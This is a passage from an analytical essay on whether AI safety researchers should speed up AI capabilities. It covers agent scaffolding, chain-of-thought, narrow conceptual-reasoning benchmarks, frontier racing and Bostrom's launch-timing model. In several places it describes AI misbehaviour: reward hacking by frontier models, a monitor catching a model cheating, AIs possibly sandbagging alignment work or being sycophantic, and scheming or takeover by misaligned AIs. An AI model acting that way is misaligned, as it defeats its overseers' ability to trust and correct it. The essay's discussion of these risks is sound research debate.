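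Reasoning before answering has indeed become central to how the best models work, and agents use many of the same tools as people. But Christiano was wrong about end-to-end training, because large-scale reinforcement learning is now one of the main ways companies make agents more capable.

Christiano also hoped to avoid reward hacking by rewarding an agent's steps according to what an overseer thought of them, whatever their results. That hope has fared badly too. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, notes that recent frontier models show behaviour like reward hacking in a variety of real uses. Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that rewarding steps this way can compete with rewarding results in many important situations, though they think a hybrid might. They also think a system built mostly from weak models with readable parts is unlikely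 to work.

Some of the safety advantage remains, because people can often still read an agent's reasoning. The monitor in the August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers caught cheating partly because Claude Opus 4.8 tended to write down what it was doing. But reinforcement learning does not specifically reward a model for keeping its reasoning honest or readable, and Greenblatt and Stastny list keeping it readable among their more ambitious projects.

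In reply to Habryka, Christiano revised his essay to say that he was defending a better understanding of agents, including how to build scaffolding, and not better ways of training them end to end. That distinction was fairly clear in 2023, but it matters less now because a company can combine better scaffolding with a model that it has trained on outcomes. Christiano thought the case for publishing what agents can do was strong even for ordinary models, so that case still holds, but the case for improving agents because they are safer is much weaker than it was.

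### Did the slow spread of chain-of-thought delay progress?

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before it answers, can produce large gains without any training. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Conjecture cites the technique to support its claim that uncovering an ability and discovering one are the same thing. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, for a few years hardly anyone knew about it outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models. Once it became widely known, companies began training models to reason this way, and the models' abilities improved significantly. Conjecture claims that this delay "drastically slowed down progress", and considers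 it reckless to draw every ability out of current techniques as soon as possible. Shah asked why anyone should believe the effect was drastic.

Christiano remembers the history differently. By his account, people outside OpenAI discovered the technique independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He thinks the technique failed to spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and because the technique didn't yet work very well.

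The timing mostly supports Christiano. In January 2022, about a year and a half after GPT-3 came out, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published the paper that made the technique famous. They found that reasoning in steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and often made smaller ones worse. Very few models were that large in 2020, but the largest GPT-3 was, so size can't explain the whole delay.

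Suppose somebody discovers a technique and keeps it secret. If models become good enough to use it after 12 months, and it becomes widely known anyway after 18, the secrecy delays progress by at most six months, because the technique would have been of little use in the first year. If several people find the technique independently within two months, as Christiano says happened here, one of them keeping quiet makes almost no difference.

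Conjecture's argument is stronger about what happened next. Besides improving test scores, the prompt suggested a new way to train models. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon built similar models. The original gain in arithmetic was tiny compared with what the prompt led to. Anyone who wants to publish a way of eliciting an ability should therefore ask whether developers could turn it into a training method, as well as how much it improves today's scores.

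Elicitation can still produce large gains. It did so for the older models that Davidson and colleagues surveyed and, more recently, for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But none of these results measures how much faster an AI could do research.

### Improving only the skills that safety needs

Greenblatt and Stastny use "deferring to AIs" to mean that a company lets its AIs do nearly all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and deciding on strategy. They think deferring in a hurry would be extremely risky, and would much rather have more time. But if time is short, they think a company should defer to AIs that are only just capable enough, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming against it.

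Weak AIs are no use for automating safety research if they lack one essential skill. For example, an AI might be excellent at running experiments but unable to judge whether an argument about alignment makes sense. Its developer would then have to wait for general progress to bring the missing skill, and by then the developer's models would be more dangerous in other ways. Greenblatt and Stastny want to develop such skills early, so that AIs can automate safety research well before the most dangerous abilities arrive. They admit that some general acceleration of AI progress "might be unavoidable".

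They suggest training models on tasks that require good judgement but still have a clear score, such as forecasting, or games in which players must decide without fully understanding the situation. A company could also pay people to produce examples of good conceptual work. It could then try many kinds of training, measure which carry over to the skills it wants, and do more of those. They are much less keen on making AI more useful in general, because that would clearly speed up AI progress.

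Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, would make AIs better at strategy first. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he argues that AIs with good strategic judgement might see that it is too dangerous for AI to keep building more capable successors, and could then persuade people to stop and help them do so. He had previously hoped to make AIs better at philosophy, but thinks strategy may be easier because the goal is clearer and developers can build on simpler strategic skills.

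Dai doesn't want AIs simply to refuse to work on capabilities, since a company could train the refusals away. He also warns that his plan could backfire if the AIs are misaligned, because being better at strategy would help them take over. One commenter pointed out that many people already have the strategic sense to see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but can't get the world to coordinate. Another worried that companies would train their models to play down the risks of making AI more capable.

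A group at Redwood Research is working on conceptual reasoning in AI models, meaning their ability to reason about questions where evidence is scarce and nobody can check the answer. On Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, the group said it planned to measure and improve this ability through elicitation. An earlier Manifund page also mentioned further training. The group wants help with questions about how AI systems should cooperate when they can predict each other but not communicate, and it expects the skill to be useful for many other kinds of safety research.

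So far the group has mainly published measurements. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests:

- **LMCA**, which counts for 60%, asks a model to rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and compares its ratings with those of experts.
- **ACCoRD**, which counts for 20%, checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, it shouldn't consider "A and B" more likely than A alone.
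- **DTBench**, which also counts for 20%, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which something can predict the model's behaviour or the model is dealing with a copy of itself.

Random guessing scores zero. Because experts disagree with each other, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85 on LMCA. The highest realistic total is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

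In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

The index has weaknesses as a training target. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the LMCA arguments, so a model could raise its score by learning her taste. But the group also had four to six people rate about 50 arguments each, and they agreed with each other more than models agreed with people. ACCoRD has a different problem, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong about everything.

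### How narrow does the gain have to be?

The main objection to all these plans is that the same weaknesses in current models hold back both safety research and capabilities research. The critic who pointed out the inconsistency about tractability argued this at length in 2026. Current models are unreliable when nobody can check their answers and bad at messy conceptual questions, which makes them worse at AI research of any kind. A model that got better at judging which alignment ideas are promising would probably also get better at judging which ideas would make AI more capable.

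The supporters partly agree. In *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a project description for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, Oesterheld's team grants that many of the skills it wants AI to have are the ones that cause the risk. Companies are already working on those skills, so the team wants to concentrate on ones that do more good than harm.

A simple calculation shows how much overlap a project can afford. Suppose it brings the automation of safety research forward by *S* months and dangerous AI forward by *D* months, after allowing for any slower progress later. Let a month of safety work before automation be worth 1, and a month after it be worth *m*. The project gains *S* months of automated research at the start of that period, each worth *m* − 1 more than the ordinary month it replaces, but loses *D* months at the end, each worth *m*. The net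 gain is

(*m* − 1)*S* − *mD*,

which is positive only if

*D*/*S* < 1 − 1/*m*.

| Value of a month with automated safety research (*m*) | Largest acceptable side effect (*D*/*S*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

For example, suppose AIs could automate safety research in 24 months, and dangerous AI would arrive in 30. A project brings automation forward by four months and dangerous AI by one. If *m* is 3, the net gain equals five months of ordinary safety research. If the same project brings dangerous AI forward by three months instead of one, it does slightly more harm than good.

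So the gain doesn't have to be very narrow if automated safety research is much more productive than human research is now. Some people expect an enormous difference. In one argument for handing research over to AIs early, a company has a three-month lead but needs 25 to 125 years' worth of intellectual progress to build its next models safely. Its researchers would have to work 100 to 500 times faster than normal, which only AIs could do.

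But *m* depends on the kind of work, and the critic stressed that some plans mostly need time. Better AI may be of little help in campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new research group or developing ways to verify how countries use their chips. For such work *m* is close to 1, and every month of acceleration is a loss. The critic doubted that even persuasive AIs would help the campaign for a pause, since the companies would have the best models and the most computing power to argue against it.

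### Do new skills stay narrow?

The critic also doubted that anyone can improve one of these skills without improving others. Training on logic puzzles has made models better at unrelated mathematics tests, and the prompt "Let's think step by step" helped with many kinds of problems. Philosophy might be an exception, since it seems less useful for building AI than for aligning it, but a model might not be able to become good at philosophy without becoming good at messy reasoning in general. Even if it could, somebody else might use the same technique to improve a model's research skills.

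In Cooper and colleagues' results, scores among each company's leading models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, which suggests that conceptual reasoning improves along with other abilities. But Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other tests and not on this index, so there is some room to improve conceptual reasoning separately. Comparing finished models can't show whether a particular technique would do that.

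The best model already answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to level off near their ceiling about a year from now. If that happens without special effort, a project to improve the abilities these tests measure can bring them forward by a year or so at most. It could do more for harder conceptual work that the tests don't cover, such as spending weeks developing a new idea.

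Greenblatt and Stastny give some reasons to expect companies to neglect the harder kinds of ability. Customers quickly notice when a model's code doesn't run, but not when its advice on an open question is subtly wrong. A company might also be uncomfortable with an AI whose judgement is too good, since the AI might conclude that the company is being reckless and tell the staff. The critic thought these abilities would probably catch up in time, either through general progress or because companies would improve them deliberately to automate their own research. The critic is probably right about research judgement, which companies do need, but companies have much less reason to make their AIs better at philosophy or at advising when to stop.

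### Is skill or trust the bottleneck?

Even if the plan works and AIs become excellent at alignment research, people would still have to trust them to do it honestly. The critic thought this would be the harder part, because current models are sometimes sycophantic or dishonest, and more intensive training may make this worse. A model that knows how to align its successor could do the job badly on purpose, or tell the researchers what they want to hear.

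If people can't rely on the AIs' work and have to redo most of it themselves, *m* is close to 1. Then even a narrow skill isn't worth accelerating, because the project gains almost nothing and still brings danger closer. The critic concluded that researchers should work on trust directly. This seemed at least as useful for a future handover as improving skills, even if improving skills had no side effects.

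Greenblatt and Stastny had already answered part of this. They assume somebody else deals with scheming, and agree that scheming would be most of the remaining risk for a careful company with months to spare. For a company that acts as companies do now, they think slightly more of the risk comes from AIs that don't scheme but aren't aligned, wise or competent enough. For example, an honest AI with poor judgement could approve a dangerous training run because it didn't notice the problem.

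That is a good reply to anyone who thinks scheming is the only problem. It doesn't show that skill matters more than trust, because their category of unwise AIs includes poorly aligned ones, and sycophancy would count against both skill and trust. They also estimate that AIs with a good start and a lead of about a month would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks. But a good start already includes having AIs that people have good reason to trust, and the critic thinks we don't know how to produce those.

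In practice, a company can't easily tell whether an AI gave a bad answer to a philosophical question because it couldn't do better or because it didn't try. Better tests of conceptual reasoning would help even if nobody used them to improve a model, so measuring this skill is easier to justify than accelerating its development.

### What would count as a narrow gain?

The critic said they would be persuaded by examples of researchers improving a narrow ability in language models with a method that has no wider application. Cooper and colleagues haven't tried to provide such examples, since they compare existing models and don't report any attempt to improve one.

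A convincing experiment would train two copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, one using the new technique and the other using methods companies already use. Researchers would compare the copies on tasks from real AI research, such as choosing which experiments to run, and on new conceptual questions, with the answers rated by people who hadn't helped design the training. Without the second copy, they might mistake the general benefit of more training for an effect of the technique.

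The tests would also have to be large enough to detect a side effect. Suppose conceptual reasoning improves by 10 points and performance on AI research by 1 point, plus or minus 4 points. The side effect could be zero or as much as half the intended gain. If points on the tests correspond to months of progress, a project in which *m* is 1.5 would be a clear benefit in the first case and a net loss in the second. But points may not correspond to months, so researchers would also need to measure how much each copy speeds up real projects in alignment and in capabilities.

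A second team should then try to misuse the method by applying it to coding, experiment design and research planning instead of philosophy. If it works just as well there, the gain only looked narrow because the first team chose narrow examples. Both teams should run their tests before anyone publishes the method, and should repeat them on a stronger model, since chain-of-thought prompting also looked useless on models that were too small. The critic suggested that groups doing this kind of work invite outsiders to look for dangers and commit in advance to a policy for handling what they find. For a method that turns out to improve AI research, that policy might have to rule out publication.

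## Can pushing the frontier on purpose be justified?

A company that trains the most capable model in the world can't claim that the gain is narrow. If it does so for the sake of safety, it needs some other reason to think the world is better off with that model sooner. Christiano thinks that when people who care about safety have sped AI up, they have done it almost entirely on purpose rather than as a side effect. His main example is OpenAI's training of GPT-3. The field was slow to spend money on simply making models larger, and some people who cared about safety did it, expecting a big advance in capabilities.

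### Building AGI before chips are plentiful

In February 2023, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and for the takeoff to be slow. The takeoff is the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He argued that an early AGI would make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes the passage in full.

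Suppose running one copy of the first AGI takes 1% of the world's AI chips. Nobody can run more than 100 copies at once, and a developer who wants a much larger successor has to wait for new chip factories. Now suppose researchers find the same method ten years later. If a dollar buys 16 times as much computing power by then, the same spending on chips pays for 1,600 copies at once. One reader of Altman's post thought that after such a delay an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, so small projects could build one too.

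Another reader pointed out that an early AGI doesn't necessarily arrive when chips are scarce. If AGI had arrived in 2023, its developer could have scaled it up quickly by spending more, because companies could still greatly increase the computing power they used. Altman's argument works best when companies are already using most of the computing power they could get.

Even if an early start slows the takeoff, the extra takeoff time has to be worth more than the ordinary time lost. Hadshar and Lintz state this condition explicitly in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which defends a view close to Altman's. For example, suppose AGI would arrive in ten years and the takeoff would last one year, but if developers hurry, AGI arrives in five years and the takeoff lasts three. Hurrying loses five ordinary years and gains two years of takeoff, so it breaks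 even only if a year of takeoff is worth two and a half ordinary years.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an answer on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a shortage of chips probably wouldn't hold back an AI takeoff for long. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might still be smart enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. There is plenty of room to improve efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. If training takes more computing power than running the finished system, the developer can run many copies as soon as training ends.

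These are strong objections. An AGI that arrives early probably uses cruder methods, so it has more room to improve. Building it early may shrink the hardware overhang but leave a larger software overhang.

The same page calls the argument "practically a non sequitur", because nobody knows how to make an AI care robustly about what its designers want, and building AIs as early as possible doesn't solve that problem. That is a little unfair to Altman, who claimed only that a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve it by experiment. But his claim assumes that people can learn what they need from systems that aren't yet dangerous.

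### Why did OpenAI want more chips?

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out that this would increase the overhang he had said he wanted to avoid. Its author didn't expect him to raise nearly that much, but even 1% would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay, the author added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

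Some readers defended the plan. One argued that new chips would go straight into AI clusters, so none would sit idle, and developers would learn about safety problems as they scaled up. The reader compared this with a world that ignored AI for twenty years while computing became 256 times cheaper. By then, $7 trillion worth of computing power would cost about $27 billion, and somebody could use it all at once.

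As another participant replied, that is the wrong comparison, because OpenAI was going to build AI either way. The choice was whether to build it with or without a huge increase in chip production. Chips used to train models today can also run copies of an AGI as soon as one exists.

The same participant's reasoning about the takeoff was much like Christiano's rule that the clawback averages zero across all inputs. If a century of progress in every field happened tonight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and the takeoff would last about a day, so speeding up *everything* can't slow the takeoff. An early start slows it only if developers speed up everything except the input that limits them. If chips are the limit, making more of them is the worst way to speed AI up.

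Because of the chip deals, OpenAI can't use the argument to defend what it did. The deals don't refute the argument itself, since people can make a good argument and then ignore it.

Later events have also weakened the claim about coordination. One reader accepted that an early AGI might be easier to coordinate around, but only if developers really tried to coordinate, and thought that ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making the race worse. OpenAI's own plan depended on developers slowing down together at critical moments. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an oil company that keeps pumping with no plan to stop, but promises to respond very well to climate change later. The essay also warned that even a sincere company might wait for a final proof of danger that never came.

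### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor in 2021. In a 2023 statement on safety, the company argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that researchers need large models to test some safety methods. It admitted a difficult trade-off, because building such models could speed up the technology it was worried about. But it didn't want the most careful researchers to work only on systems far behind the frontier.

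A leading company can also influence its rivals. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, but Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit.

The remaining argument is that somebody will build dangerous AI, so it is better if a careful company builds it first. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if an ordinary company builds it first and 12% if a careful one does. If a careful company enters the race with a 25% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 18%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry, both risks could rise. An increase of one percentage point in each would bring the overall risk to 19%, still lower than if the careful company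 had stayed out, while an increase of three points would bring it to 21%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the company must have a real chance of getting there first and must still be more careful than its rivals when it does. Competition threatens the second condition more, because a company that has to keep up will be tempted to skip the same precautions its rivals skip.

In 2023 Christiano thought that OpenAI was probably harmful overall and that Anthropic was plausibly beneficial, though he wouldn't have chosen to do the same. He was fairly sympathetic to the view that researchers shouldn't scale up models faster to study safety problems sooner. On this view, they could do the research that already works at the current scale, design experiments that detect problems earlier, and prepare for stronger models until others build them. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments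 against this view unpersuasive, but he thought the question was far from settled.

His reasons differ from those he gave for defending RLHF. People who set out to improve capabilities will usually improve them much more than people who do so by accident. And, as he said of waiting in general, the easy discoveries that a stronger model allows will still be there later.

### Asking people to stop

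Soares takes a harder line. In 2023 he called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked people who were doing it directly and for its own sake to stop. He thought it contributed significantly to the destruction of everything he loved. He considers it essential to build AGI eventually, so he didn't want AI research to stop forever. He made an exception for alignment researchers whose work sometimes advances capabilities, though he wouldn't make all the same trade-offs they do.

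The request still has a point despite this exception, because plenty of people work on capabilities for their own sake and think it is good. One person's objection that no reader would consider themselves the villain is therefore too pessimistic. But the exception doesn't settle the difficult case of Anthropic, which deliberately trains frontier models and says it does so for safety. Soares acknowledged that people who simply want to work on capabilities will find a way to call it alignment.

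Another participant asked why such a request would have any effect when China exists. But if others would do the work anyway, that also weakens the careful company's case for pushing the frontier. If its rivals are only a few months behind, it also has limited influence over the final outcome, and it has added one more competitor.

*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a LessWrong essay from September 2025, makes a charge that has some support in the founders' earlier work. Amodei led research at OpenAI when it trained GPT-3, the deliberate advance that Christiano singled out, and several other Anthropic founders worked on it too. In Anthropic's favour, it had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and kept it for research. But Anthropic now competes at the frontier, and its best models help set the pace for other developers.

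Access is also a weaker reason to push the frontier than influence is. Safety researchers need to study the best models, but they don't necessarily need to build them. Outside testers already study some frontier models before release, and the automated researchers in the August 2026 study did much of their work on small open models. A safety-minded company that builds its own frontier models has an advantage when researchers need to change how a model is trained or see all of its internal workings. The size of that advantage depends on how much access other developers would give outsiders.

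### What waiting costs people alive today

Some arguments for speed do not involve overhangs or safety research. In the discussion of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Shah mentioned the arguments that geopolitics might get worse and that AGI could help with the world's other problems, including other threats to human survival.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops a detailed case for advancing AI because of its direct benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal disease. His calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

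In the simplest version, the average person has 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *p* can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

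One critic said that this would justify a deal that kills 97% of people to extend the lives of the other 3%. The reply was that the simple model omits too much to be used for deciding what risk is acceptable. The model also compares launching immediately with never launching, when the more realistic choice is how long to wait.

Bostrom's next model assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *s* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

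(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, *s* is about 0.105 and the break-even risk is 18.6%. At that level, another year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four in five of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch, so the gain and loss from waiting are about equal.

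The table gives some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

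Delays are usually longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow, and people don't have to wait long when it is very fast.

Bostrom also varies what people value. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years if people value each year 3% less than the one before, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. Old, sick and poor people generally gain more from an early launch than young, comfortable people, so giving extra weight to the worst off also shortens the wait.

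### Fast to AGI, then a pause

The version most relevant to deliberate acceleration separates the time until developers can build AGI from the time they then wait before using it widely. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once researchers can study the AGI itself, the risk falls by 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

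Suppose the initial risk is 20%. If nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best pause in the model is about nine months. If developers can build AGI sooner, the best choice is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This brings the launch forward by about four and a half years but, at the rates above, raises the risk of killing everyone from 9.4% to 10.5%. In the model, roughly a tenth of the people alive today would die during those four and a half years without the earlier launch.

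The advice depends on safety work becoming far more productive once AGI exists. In this scenario, safety work reduces the risk about 23 times as fast in the first months after AGI as it did before, and almost six times as fast in the following year. Christiano's central guess was that later time is only twice as valuable as earlier time. Nobody has measured the burst of progress that Bostrom expects. Anthropic's experience in 2026 also suggests that researchers can have access to a system and still miss a serious problem.

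The model also assumes that people can speed AI up without making the later pause harder. But the most obvious way to speed it up is to race, and racing companies are less likely to pause for 1.3 years.

### What the timing model leaves out

Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A rate of 1/40 gives the right life expectancy, but it means that 2.5% of people die every year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are young enough to survive the next decade. With that lower rate, the formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6% instead of 18.6%.

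Counting future generations changes the answer even more. If only humanity's survival matters, ordinary deaths don't affect the calculation, and the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 0.1% a year. The table compares the results when the initial risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year.

| What people lose by waiting | Yearly rate | Launch when risk falls to | Wait |
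|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Lives, at today's death rate | 0.76% | 6% | 11 years |
| Humanity's survival, to other causes | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But correcting one number still lengthens the wait from months to years, without any change in moral outlook.

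In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of deploying AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks. He warned that spreading safety techniques might not always make humanity safer, because it could encourage such people to deploy AGI.

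Someone who gives no weight to people who don't exist yet can still reject Bostrom's conclusion, because many people want their children to have good lives and the world to continue after them, and his calculation leaves these wishes out. One commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* thought Altman might sincerely favour speed because he cares most about people alive now. Another doubted that ordinary people would accept a 7% chance of extinction to reach immortality slightly sooner.

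Age doesn't determine who supports acceleration either. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Haggstrom writes at 58 that he worries AI might kill him before he reaches 65. He calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances, and criticises both Bostrom's paper and one that Amodei published at about the same time.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom replied that he wasn't defending the view that only existing people matter, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He writes in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy, though he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, research might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent.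 These are good reasons to avoid a badly designed pause, but they aren't reasons to speed up AI development.

### Will developers slow down at the end?

Altman, Anthropic and Bostrom all rely on somebody slowing down later. Bostrom prefers the kind of pause Carlsmith described, in which the leading developer uses up its lead. This needs no new regulator, but Bostrom found it unclear who was ahead in 2026 and thought any lead was only a few months long. A lead that short might cover the first burst of safety progress in his model, which lasts 3.6 months, but not the productive year after it. A longer pause would require competitors or governments to join in.

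In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This has some logic, since a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose influence and delay dangerous AI very little. But the change weakens the claim that a careful company would behave differently in a close race, which is when its care would matter most. In the example above, the careful company's 12% risk moves closer to its rivals' 20%.

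In September, two months after industry employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed about the need to slow down and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

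If evaluators get enough access, safety researchers will have less need to build their own frontier models, which would weaken one of Anthropic's original reasons for competing. A pace shared among developers would help the other arguments more than a promise to admit evaluators, because those arguments all depend on having time in the last stages of development, and the promise doesn't provide any.

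Governments haven't provided that time either. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which no court can enforce, on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. A few days earlier Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence than the statements, because the companies gave something up. They show that a leading developer will sometimes stop when its own systems misbehave or its security is inadequate. But OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and Anthropic planned a delay of at least six weeks, while the optimal pause in Bostrom's model is often more than a year. A company that hurries to the frontier now, expecting to slow down there, is therefore relying on its rivals to pause for much longer than any of them has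 so far.
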